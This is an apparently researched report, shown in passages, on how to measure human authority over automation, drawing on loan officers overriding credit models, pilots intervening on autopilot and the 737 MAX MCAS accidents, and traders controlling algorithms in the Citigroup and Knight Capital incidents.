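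Stein is much more suspicious of credit scores but also wants people to review refusals and check whether the applicant has paid rent and utility bills on time, especially if the applicant has little credit history. He complains that existing reviews can be "more theoretical than real" and just confirm the refusal. He recalls reports that Larry Lindsey, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, couldn't get a Toys "R" Us credit card in 1996 because of his score, apparently after too many credit checks. The trade press expected lenders to look harder at such refusals. Stein wonders whether refusing a poor or elderly applicant ever had the same effect.

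Longhofer suggests two reasons why reviewers might confirm refusals too readily. A proper review takes effort, and the investors who buy mortgages from lenders may not want a loan that the model first rejected. In the second case, the underwriter formally decides on the loan, but the investor has much of the real authority. Telling underwriters to override more refusals would not help if the lender could not sell the loans they approved. These arguments come from people with experience and, in some cases, interests. They show that a low override rate at a lender can have causes outside the lender, but not how often reviewers defer to the model.

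### Do overrides improve lending?

When a loan officer approves an applicant with a low credit score, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repays. But it never learns whether the high scorers its officers refused would have repaid. The bank may therefore be able to prove from its own records that officers approved bad borrowers, but not that they turned away good ones.

The FDIC expects managers to keep the codes that identify exception loans and to compare those loans with ones made within the rules. For low-side overrides, a comparison with all the bank's other loans sets a very high standard, because most of those borrowers scored well above the cut-off. It would be fairer to compare them with loans to borrowers who only just passed, who are the riskiest the bank accepts under its own rules. If the overridden loans do as well as those, the officers have chosen well.

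*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes the results of earlier research as mixed. It cites Puri, Rocholl and Steffen (2011), who found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from other loans. That is a good result if the borrowers would otherwise have failed to qualify, because the bank made more loans of the same quality. It also cites Degryse and colleagues (2013), who found that discretion helped to predict defaults beyond what public information could.

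Costello and colleagues then ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that sold goods to other businesses on credit. Together the suppliers had nearly 500,000 customers, and they used a model from Credit2B that scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Some suppliers required staff to follow the recommendation, while others let them depart from it a little or with a senior manager's approval. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the limit. Moving it also changed the credit report that many suppliers required for approval, so staff could depart from the model and still have the paperwork they needed.

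Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came from customers that were private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, about which there was very little public information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. The researchers infer that the model could already use much of the information available online, so people had an advantage only where they knew something from dealing with the customer.

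The slider made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted some late payers to win sales, a trade-off that a model built to predict late payment leaves out. Suppliers with the slider also saw their total orders grow by 68% more than the others did, but the researchers couldn't connect the extra orders to particular customers, so this explanation remains a guess.

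Two months is a short time to judge credit, and these suppliers charged no interest, so the result may not apply to banks. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares easy overrides with difficult ones rather than with none. Still, random assignment makes the experiment unusually good evidence that a right to override can improve decisions when people have information the system lacks.

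Credit2B made overriding easier but didn't save the adjustments that staff made with the slider, so a buyer who wanted an override rate would have found no record to calculate it from. Costello and colleagues had to infer the adjustments from the gap between the recommended limit and the amount actually lent, which averaged 62%. Unlike a yes-or-no decision, a credit limit can be changed by a little or a lot, so an assessor also has to decide how large a change counts as an override.

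The benefit was much less clear at the Chinese lender, whose officers overrode so many refusals. Chen and colleagues estimated what each loan would have earned on the model's terms and compared this with what it earned on the officer's terms. The officers' average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, against an estimated 12,109 for the model. As a share of each loan's amount, the officers' contribution averaged only 0.2%, and they reduced the profit in about 43% of cases.

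The officers' judgement may not explain the gain, because most of the difference in profit came from loan size. Very few borrowers failed to repay the principal, partly because the company pursued debts hard, even contacting borrowers' relatives. The researchers also assumed that a borrower would have been equally likely to default under the model's terms. Under these conditions, an officer who simply lends more will usually appear to add profit. Once the researchers controlled for changes in amount, interest rate and term, approving a loan that the model would refuse was no longer significantly associated with profit.

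In the paper, loan officers contributed more when their notes recorded information the model didn't have, such as a son willing to support the family business or a legal dispute that was about to end. Their contribution was lower by about 1 percentage point of the amount lent when they came from the same town as the borrower. They also contributed less when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The company displayed all the officers' progress on a large screen to pressure them to keep up. Loans approved during the busiest hours were also slightly worse.

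In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans they approved. Afterwards, notes about business prospects and family support were more strongly linked to profit, and the penalty for hometown ties shrank, but pressure from colleagues did more damage. The value of letting the same people override a system can therefore depend on how their employer rewards them.

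A careful loan officer would also ask for financial statements that the model had already processed, so it is questionable for Chen and colleagues to treat such requests as a sign of distrust in algorithms. They found lower profits in these cases, but the link became statistically insignificant when they considered all the other factors together, so it gives managers little reason to discourage officers from checking.

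Chen and colleagues describe a study of car lending by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in which machines did better than human underwriters, who set prices too low to win business and were worse at complicated cases. According to Scienaptic AI, a vendor of lending software, the study was a randomised experiment covering 2 million applications, and the machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable. Liu (2022) found that a model beat loan officers at another Chinese small-business lender because the officers used fewer facts and gave too much weight to striking ones. Both studies compared machines with people working without them. They explain why officers might override badly, but they don't test what happens when an officer sees the machine's recommendation first.

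*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the human evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of either the people or the algorithm alone. In a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang), evaluators did much better when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

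The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a real mistake. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 ASU News interview, Lu says that the algorithm was already very accurate and that following it was usually right. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they disagreed because the algorithm's own reasons seemed to contradict each other. Their corrections reduced wrongful refusals without a significant increase in bad loans.

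Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements with it more accurate but did not greatly change how often they disagreed. A manager who looked only at the override rate would have seen little sign of this improvement.

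## Counting interventions: pilots and autopilots

A loan officer has one chance to override the score on each application, so overrides can be counted per application. An airline pilot can take over from the autopilot at any moment, so there is no obvious number of chances to divide by. If a pilot switches the autopilot off once during a two-hour flight, the rate could be given as once per flight, 0.5 times per hour, or one second in 7,200. These rates are all correct, but none shows whether the pilot intervened as often as needed.

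Dividing by the number of times the automation was doing something wrong would be more useful, but airlines rarely know that number. When a pilot notices early that the aircraft is coming in too fast and slows it down, nothing happens that anyone would investigate. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) found that safety reports rarely capture such successes, partly because pilots regard them as an ordinary part of the job. Flight data show that a pilot changed something, but not why.

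Pilots also intervene for different reasons. They fly by hand because they planned to, usually just after take-off and before landing. They change the autopilot's targets, such as the heading or altitude, because a controller asked them to or because of a storm ahead. Sometimes they take over because the automation has failed or is doing the wrong thing. Only this last case resembles a loan officer rejecting a score, since in the others the pilot usually doesn't think the automation is wrong.

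### Flying by hand

Airline pilots fly by hand for a few minutes per flight. *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, gives an average of less than five minutes, based on flight data from three large airlines. *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (Rice and Winter, 2019) gives a range of three to six minutes for larger aircraft. *Who's Flying Your Plane?* (Gavett, 2011) repeats an older Associated Press figure of only 80 seconds in a typical two-hour flight.

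Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that pilots use automated systems 90% of the time. That would leave 12 minutes of hand flying in a two-hour flight, nine times as much as the Associated Press figure. The officials had no industry-wide analysis to support their estimate, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The inspector general concluded that the FAA was "not well positioned" to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. Of the nine randomly chosen airlines that auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. RASG-PA's figure came from data that many airlines already record, so the main obstacle seems to be that few people have analysed the data.

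Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of the pilots' authority, because rules determine much of their autopilot use. The FAA generally doesn't allow the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off, and airlines have to use it at high altitudes where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing. Airlines also set their own rules. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Managers at one US airline told the inspector general's auditors that pilots could fly by hand in "low-threat" environments, but that the airline rarely, if ever, flew in them.

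A pilot flying by hand may still be following a computer's instructions. The computer calculates how to follow the route, a display called the flight director shows how to steer, and the pilot moves the controls to match. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 Boeing 747 pilots how they kept in practice. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, and only two at least sometimes turned off both. Minutes of hand-flying therefore measure practice at moving the controls better than they measure independent judgement.

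### Changing the autopilot's targets

Pilots change the autopilot's targets so routinely that a count of these changes would mostly reflect traffic and weather. No good published rate seems to exist. The closest evidence is a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, which Holbrook and colleagues cite. Only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival route, staying within a mile of its centre line and within 300 feet of its altitude limits, so departing from the published plan is normal. The study didn't establish why the other flights departed from it, but a controller's instruction or a storm would be a good reason.

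Some of the changes pilots make to an autopilot's targets are corrections. In one flight that Holbrook and colleagues examined, the pilot reset the target speed early and so avoided flying too fast at 1,000 feet. An auditor who counted only how often pilots switched the autopilot off would miss this correction.

Pilots may also change targets to avoid taking over. PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of the FAA, the aviation industry and researchers, looked for accidents in which pilots were reluctant to take control. It defined this reluctance to include continuing to use malfunctioning automation and spending time reprogramming it. Ten changes of target in a minute could therefore mean that a pilot is managing the automation skilfully or should have switched it off.

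### Taking over when something is wrong

The most widely quoted figure on pilots' interventions comes from the PARC/CAST report. Trained observers rode in the cockpit on 9,155 normal flights worldwide and recorded anything that could make the flight more complicated or less safe. They recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights.

The category behind the 20% figure covers every system on the aircraft, including the engines, and faults that the airline knew about before departure and was allowed to leave unrepaired. It leaves out flights on which the automation worked correctly but followed a wrong instruction that a pilot had entered. The rate at which pilots take over from the autopilot could therefore be lower or higher than 20%, though it is probably much lower.

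Later accounts have made the figure sound stronger. Holbrook and colleagues describe it as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", and Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* says that pilots intervene on a fifth of flights. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, says that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident involving human error. This number can be derived from the 20% figure. There were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016, and 20% of these is 125,800. Holbrook and Null, who make the same comparison, note that human error has played a part in up to 80% of accidents, and dividing 125,800 by 0.8 gives 157,250.

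The arithmetic is right, but it treats every flight with a malfunction as one that the pilots kept safe. A crew that sets off with a known fault and follows the checklist has done its job without necessarily preventing an accident. ALPA is still right that accident statistics omit most of what pilots do well. Malfunctions played a part in more than half of the 20 major incidents that PARC/CAST studied, and the working group regarded these incidents as ones where the pilots had managed the danger successfully.

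A better figure is available for how often crews catch their own mistakes in using the automation, such as entering the wrong altitude. In the PARC/CAST data, crews noticed and dealt with 52% of these mistakes before they led to anything else, while 37% led to a further error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state. The 52% is close to a detection rate, but only for errors in what people told the automation to do, and it leaves out any mistakes that the observers missed.

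To count true takeovers, an auditor also has to exclude cases where the autopilot disconnects itself, for example because it loses sensor readings it needs. The pilot then has to fly, but has not chosen to override the autopilot. A fleet with unreliable autopilots could record many of these handovers even if its pilots never questioned the automation.

### Limits that pilots can and can't push through

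An aircraft's design determines which interventions are possible. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the rudder and other control surfaces. The computers can also keep the pilot from flying into a dangerous state, such as a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

Pilots can push through a soft protection but not a hard one. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn once the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who uses enough force can bank further. When its systems are working normally, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees however far the pilot moves the control stick.

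Hard protections let pilots react at full strength without having to judge where the limit is. PARC/CAST gives the example of US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. US investigators concluded that the Airbus's protection against stalling helped. The main argument for soft protections is that the computers can be wrong. In 2008, false sensor readings caused the computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The captain told investigators that pulling back on the stick seemed to have no effect at first.

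When a hard protection is active, the pilot can't override it, so those moments don't belong in the denominator of an override rate. The auditor should list them separately, because the designers have the real authority in those moments. A list of soft protections is also useful, since a pilot has to know that more force will override one before trying it.

When certain sensors or computers fail, an Airbus switches to simpler control rules with fewer protections. On Air France Flight 447, the crew lost stall protection along with the airspeed readings. In the accidents that PARC/CAST studied, malfunctions often occurred together with pilots relying on protections that were no longer there. Such a failure gives the pilot more authority, but at a moment when it is unusually difficult to use.

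### The time budget

A right to take over is useful only if the pilot can use it in time. For any particular failure, the time budget runs from the moment it begins until harm becomes unavoidable. The pilot has to do three things within it:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm is unavoidable

The time a pilot has to act includes the time the aircraft takes to respond. A pilot may have minutes if the autopilot slowly drifts off course at 35,000 feet, but only seconds if it pushes the nose down just after take-off.

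A designer who relies on the pilot has to know how long slow pilots take as well as typical ones. Suppose harm becomes unavoidable 10 seconds after a failure and the average pilot responds in 4. If one pilot in twenty needs 12 seconds, one failure in twenty will still end in harm. A pilot who responds in 4 seconds to a single expected fault may also need much longer when several alarms go off at once.

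### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the estimate of the pilot's response is wrong. Boeing had added a system called MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

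The pilots could override MCAS in two ways. Switches on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two other switches cut the electric power to the stabiliser's motor, so MCAS could no longer move it. On earlier 737s, a pilot could also stop an automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the control column, the most natural reaction to a falling nose. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, which was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back.

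A US House committee that investigated the aircraft's development published its findings in 2020. They include an internal Boeing document that put a typical pilot's reaction time at about 4 seconds and described a test in which the pilot took more than 10 seconds, with a catastrophic result. The margin between a typical reaction and disaster was at most about 6 seconds in that test, though not necessarily on every flight.

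The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it to move. On the accident flights, the pilots had to work out what was wrong while the bad sensor also triggered a stall warning, which shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Lion Air's pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

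The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives the times for Flight 302:

| Seconds after MCAS first acted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down |
| 12 | The pilots moved it back, but only slightly |
| 20 | MCAS pushed the nose down again |
| 28 | The pilots moved the stabiliser part of the way back |
| 35 | The first officer called for the power to be cut, and the captain agreed |
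| 41 | MCAS tried to act again, without effect |
| About 190 | The pilots used the electric switches again |
| 200 | MCAS pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed within half a minute |

The crew found the right switches, but took much longer than 4 seconds, and by then the stabiliser was far out of position. Cutting the power stopped MCAS but didn't move the stabiliser back. The pilots couldn't turn the wheel that moves it by hand, because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed hard against the stabiliser. They apparently restored the power so they could use the electric switches again, which also let MCAS act again. An assessor should therefore ask whether an override only stops the system or also reverses its effects, and how long each takes.

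On Lion Air Flight 610, the pilots reversed the automated system's stabiliser movements more than 20 times. A count of interventions would have made this crew look unusually active, but they never cut electric power to the stabiliser motor. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor, moved the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

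That flight supports the view that the pilots' authority was real. The National Transportation Safety Board later argued that the Ethiopian crew could also have recovered by following the existing procedures, and it criticised the final Ethiopian report for including too little about the crew's performance. The Ethiopian pilots had left the engines near take-off power, which made the stabiliser harder to move. But Boeing's safety case depended on almost every crew responding correctly and quickly, and only one of the three crews saved the aircraft. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines.

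Boeing then changed the system instead of relying on pilots to react faster. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't push the nose down further than a pilot can correct by pulling back on the column. Pilots now have much more time to respond, because a slow response no longer lets the system push the nose down repeatedly.

### Whether pilots can still fly without the automation

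Bainbridge argued that skills decay without use, which implies that pilots may also need more time as automation improves. Casner and colleagues tested this with their 16 US airline pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. In a 747 simulator, the pilots flew with different amounts of automation, navigated without the flight management computer and dealt with planted instrument failures.

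The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or flight director, they left their course on only 1 of 48 occasions. They were less steady when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two manual set-ups, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. Without the computer, they had to use older radio beacons, keep track of where they were and work out what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Most could still tune the equipment, so they had not simply forgotten which buttons to press.

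For the instrument failures, the researchers switched off the system that would normally warn the crew:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

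Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many took too long to work out what it was or what to do. During the airspeed failure, half of them set off the stall warning 4 to 13 times. Casner and colleagues didn't publish reaction times for each step, but their results suggest that deciding takes more of the available time than noticing. A test that records only whether a pilot noticed a fault would have made these pilots look much safer than they were.

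The researchers also asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure. This fits the idea that people keep their skills by following what the automation does. But the study had 16 pilots and no earlier test of them, so it can't show that inattention caused the decline. The co-pilot was working for the researchers and had orders not to point out problems, so a real crew might have done better.

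Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) was less reassuring about hand control. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the time since flight school. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed on average. Both findings can be right, because a pilot can become noticeably less precise and still stay within the limits.

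Because recent practice matters, average minutes per flight can also mislead. Suppose pilots fly by hand for 5 minutes on every flight, and the two pilots take turns. A short-haul pilot with 40 flights a month gets 100 minutes of practice, while a long-haul pilot with 4 flights gets only 10. An airline should therefore count minutes per pilot per month.

Pilots' own accounts aren't a good substitute. The inspector general cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores in basic manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4.

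The newest evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of more than 20 airlines by the company International Development of Technology. About 30% of respondents said they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. In a separate analysis of one airline's data, 25 to 30% of pilots began to use a lot of rudder after switching off the autopilot during an approach, though their landings weren't necessarily bad. The company's president also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off. These findings come from a conference talk that gave few details of the methods, so they are better evidence that airlines should measure the problem than of how large it is.

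Monitoring manual flying can discourage pilots from doing it. Some respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that monitoring software will flag their deviations. EASA recommends using the same kind of monitoring to judge the benefits and drawbacks of manual flying. If an airline uses the data to find fault with individual pilots, it may record fewer deviations only because its pilots leave the autopilot on, and they will then be less prepared when they have to take over.

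## Finding where control lies: traders and trading algorithms

A pilot may have only seconds to take over but has just one aircraft to watch, while a trading algorithm can send hundreds of orders a second. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms in the UK, describes one case in its *Final Notice* (2024). In May 2021 a software bug caused Citigroup's London trading firm to send an exchange 1,066,493 orders, at about 600 a second. Checking them at one second each would have taken a person 37 eight-hour days.

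Nobody can review individual orders at that speed, so people exercise their authority at other points. They choose the algorithm and its settings, and they set limits for a machine to enforce. While the algorithm trades, they respond to alerts, and they can stop everything with a kill switch.

### One order's path

Regulators have published an unusually detailed account of one order because it went wrong. On 2 May 2022 a trader at the same Citigroup firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares using an execution algorithm, which splits a large order into many small ones and sends them to exchanges over time. But the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

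Like the protections on aircraft, the firm's limits were either hard, blocking an order outright, or soft, producing a warning that the trader could override. The table shows what happened to the basket at each control, using figures from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets in the UK.

| Time | Control point | What happened | Who could still act |
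|---|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | Order entry | The trader entered the wrong amount and chose an algorithm | The trader could correct the entry |
| 08:56 | Limits in the order system | Hard limits stopped $248 billion, and the trader overrode the soft limits | The trader could cancel the whole basket |
| 08:56 | Final confirmation | The screen showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" | The trader could still cancel before any order reached an exchange |
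| 08:56:40 | Entry to the trading system | The system refused $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets, and raised 284 alerts about the size of the other orders | Monitoring staff could raise the alarm |
| Until 09:10:30 | Automatic checks during trading | Four controls suspended orders worth $163 billion | Monitoring staff could raise the alarm or release suspended orders |
| 09:10:30 | Cancellation | The trader cancelled the basket | Cancelling stopped further sales but didn't reverse the $1.4 billion already sold |

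Automatic controls stopped about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. The trader stopped most of the rest, but had missed three chances to do so before any order reached an exchange.

On the entry screen, the trader checked the basket's value in only one field. A data feed had failed, so that field showed minus 58 million, which looked like the expected amount. Other fields showed the correct total. The warning box then listed 711 messages but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. Sixty-five concerned hard limits and 646 concerned soft limits, and the trader overrode all 646 with one click. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and didn't give the amount because market data was missing. The confirmation screen gave a total, but the trader accepted it.

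A log could record this click as one override or as 646. Either way, a high override rate would be a bad sign here, because the trader overrode a safeguard without reading its warnings. An auditor therefore needs to separate overrides that stop an algorithm from those that let it continue.

The algorithm the trader chose also limited the damage, because it spread the sales over the rest of the day. After nearly 14 minutes, only $1.4 billion had been sold. An algorithm that tried to sell everything at once would have left almost no time to cancel.

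### Who controls the limits

The people who set the limits had much of the authority over what this trader could do. Citigroup introduced a hard limit on a basket's total value at its equivalent New York desk in 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft limit of $100 million. With New York's hard limit, the system would have cancelled the whole basket. London also had a hard limit on the order for each stock, but at $2 billion it was too high to stop most of those orders. The firm cut it to $250 million three days later.

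People can neglect limits just as they neglect alerts. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the May 2022 error. During that error, the control suspended only 8 of the 284 orders. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at the old threshold.

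Limits can also be too easy to change. The PRA found that derivatives traders at the firm had changed a maximum value in its automated quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, raising it 31 times. An internal committee was supposed to approve such changes, but the traders didn't know this and never asked. They had authority over a limit that was meant to restrain them, and an auditor who looked only at individual trades would have seen no sign of their interventions.

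For every limit, an assessor should ask who can change it, when somebody last reviewed it, and how often it stops an order. A limit that never stops an order may be correctly set well above normal trading, or it may be too high to stop even a serious error. Comparing it with the largest order the desk has good reason to send will usually show which.

### How often people step in

The notices on Citigroup give counts for particular incidents but no normal rate of intervention. Such a rate would also mean different things for different kinds of algorithm.

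A trader using an execution algorithm decides what to buy or sell, and the algorithm decides when to trade and in what portions. Cancellations are as hard to turn into a rate as a pilot's takeovers, but a rate is easier to calculate for suspended orders. At Citigroup, a monitoring desk had the authority to release orders that the system had suspended, so an auditor could divide the number released by the number suspended. For soft limits, an auditor could divide the number of overridden warnings by the total number of soft warnings.

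Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft limits. After a smaller incident that November, a trader said that the warning box appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. If traders override nearly every warning on ordinary days, the limits are probably too tight or the data too poor, and the traders will learn to click through them without reading.

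A market-making system continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. People decide how it calculates prices, how large a position it may build and when it runs, but they don't choose its individual trades. Interventions per quote would be close to zero at any firm, so interventions per trading day would be more informative.

Interventions can also become rarer because a firm automates them after an error. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In October 2011 its market-making desk accidentally left test data in use after a weekend exercise, and on Monday morning the system issued quotes based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight then changed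 the system to stop quoting after it had made a trade, so nobody would have to notice the first bad trade in time to stop the next one.

Some investment funds follow a model that decides what to hold. If such a fund trades slowly, its managers have time to review every trade, but they may leave the model alone on principle. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) quotes the practitioner E.P. Chan, who considers it "seldom a good idea to manually override a model", even in a treacherous market. His advice doesn't show how often fund managers follow it. A fund that did follow it would have an override rate close to zero by design. Its managers would exercise their authority by choosing the model and deciding how much money to give it, so an assessor should look for records of those decisions.

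### What the rules require

US and European rules mainly require limits, monitoring and the ability to stop trading, and don't require a person to approve each order. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers and dealers with access to the markets. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, that are wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The firm must describe its controls in writing and regularly review their effectiveness, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

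The UK kept RTS 6, the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, after leaving the EU. The FCA's summary of the requirements includes limits on price, value and volume before an order goes out, and real-time monitoring of all trading. The kill switch must immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms work and be in contact with the people who can use the kill switch. The firm must also assess its own compliance every year.

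The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate limits for checking orders before they were sent, but many of the weaknesses concerned people's roles, knowledge and workload. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the limits, and some lists of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate each one. Some compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. At some firms, a few people had to handle a very large number of alerts about possible market abuse.

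The FCA required formal assurances of improvement, called attestations, from two of the ten firms, according to its response to a freedom-of-information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA's review drew on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. These sources are better evidence that the limits exist than that staff would respond well to an alert. The published findings also don't include how often anyone intervened, so other firms can't use them as a benchmark.

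### From the first wrong order to the stop

When limits fail, the most useful measurement is how long people take to stop the algorithm. As with pilots, it helps to separate the time to notice from the time to decide and act. Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 and Citigroup's basket error differed greatly in this respect:

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before the first wrong trade | 97 emails, starting 89 minutes before the market opened | 711 messages in one box |
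| First sign that somebody saw a problem | Around the time the market opened | About 10 minutes after trading began |
| Time from first wrong order to stop | About 45 minutes | 13 minutes 50 seconds |
| Trades | 4 million trades, from 212 customer orders | $1.4 billion of shares sold |
| Loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |

Knight's staff noticed the problem early but took too long to stop the system. A technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the positions also held trades from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

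Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers developed the same fault as the eighth. The SEC concluded that the technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With such guidance, they could have stopped the trading before they understood the fault.

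At Citigroup, by contrast, most of the delay came before the trader noticed the problem. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report to check a junior colleague's entry and saw that the desk had a rapidly growing bet against European shares. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket three and a half minutes later. If the colleague's entry had not needed checking, the sales might have continued for much longer.

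The people responsible for noticing such errors didn't stop this one. The staff who usually monitored alerts were on leave, and the desk covering for them didn't act on the 284 alerts. Staff on the covering desk saw the market falling and checked the news and called other desks to find out why, but they didn't connect the fall with their own firm's order. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

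In the May 2021 incident, the exchange noticed the surge in orders at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped it by 14:45. Based on a rate of 600 orders a second, the fault had probably lasted about 12 minutes before then, and the firm sent roughly another 650,000 orders after the exchange noticed. The bug had disabled the control that should have alerted Citigroup's own staff. The IT team asked the trading desk for approval before cancelling the order, so an assessor should also find out who may use a kill switch without approval.

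A firm can compare these times with the losses it can bear. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute that the fault lasted. At that rate, if a firm could afford to lose $20 million, its staff would have about two minutes to notice and stop a fault. Losses don't build up so evenly in practice, and Knight's final loss also depended on the prices at which it could sell its unwanted shares. But if staff need ten minutes, the firm clearly can't rely on them and needs an automatic stop.

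### Whether intervention helps

Knight's failed repair shows that people can make a problem worse by intervening, as Citigroup staff did on a smaller scale in May 2018. A client wanted to move a holding of 3.5 million shares to the firm, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw only the alert about the purchase, so they split that order in two and sent it again. The first part, for 2 million shares, went through without the matching sale. This pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The staff had intervened promptly, but their alert system did not show that the two orders belonged together.

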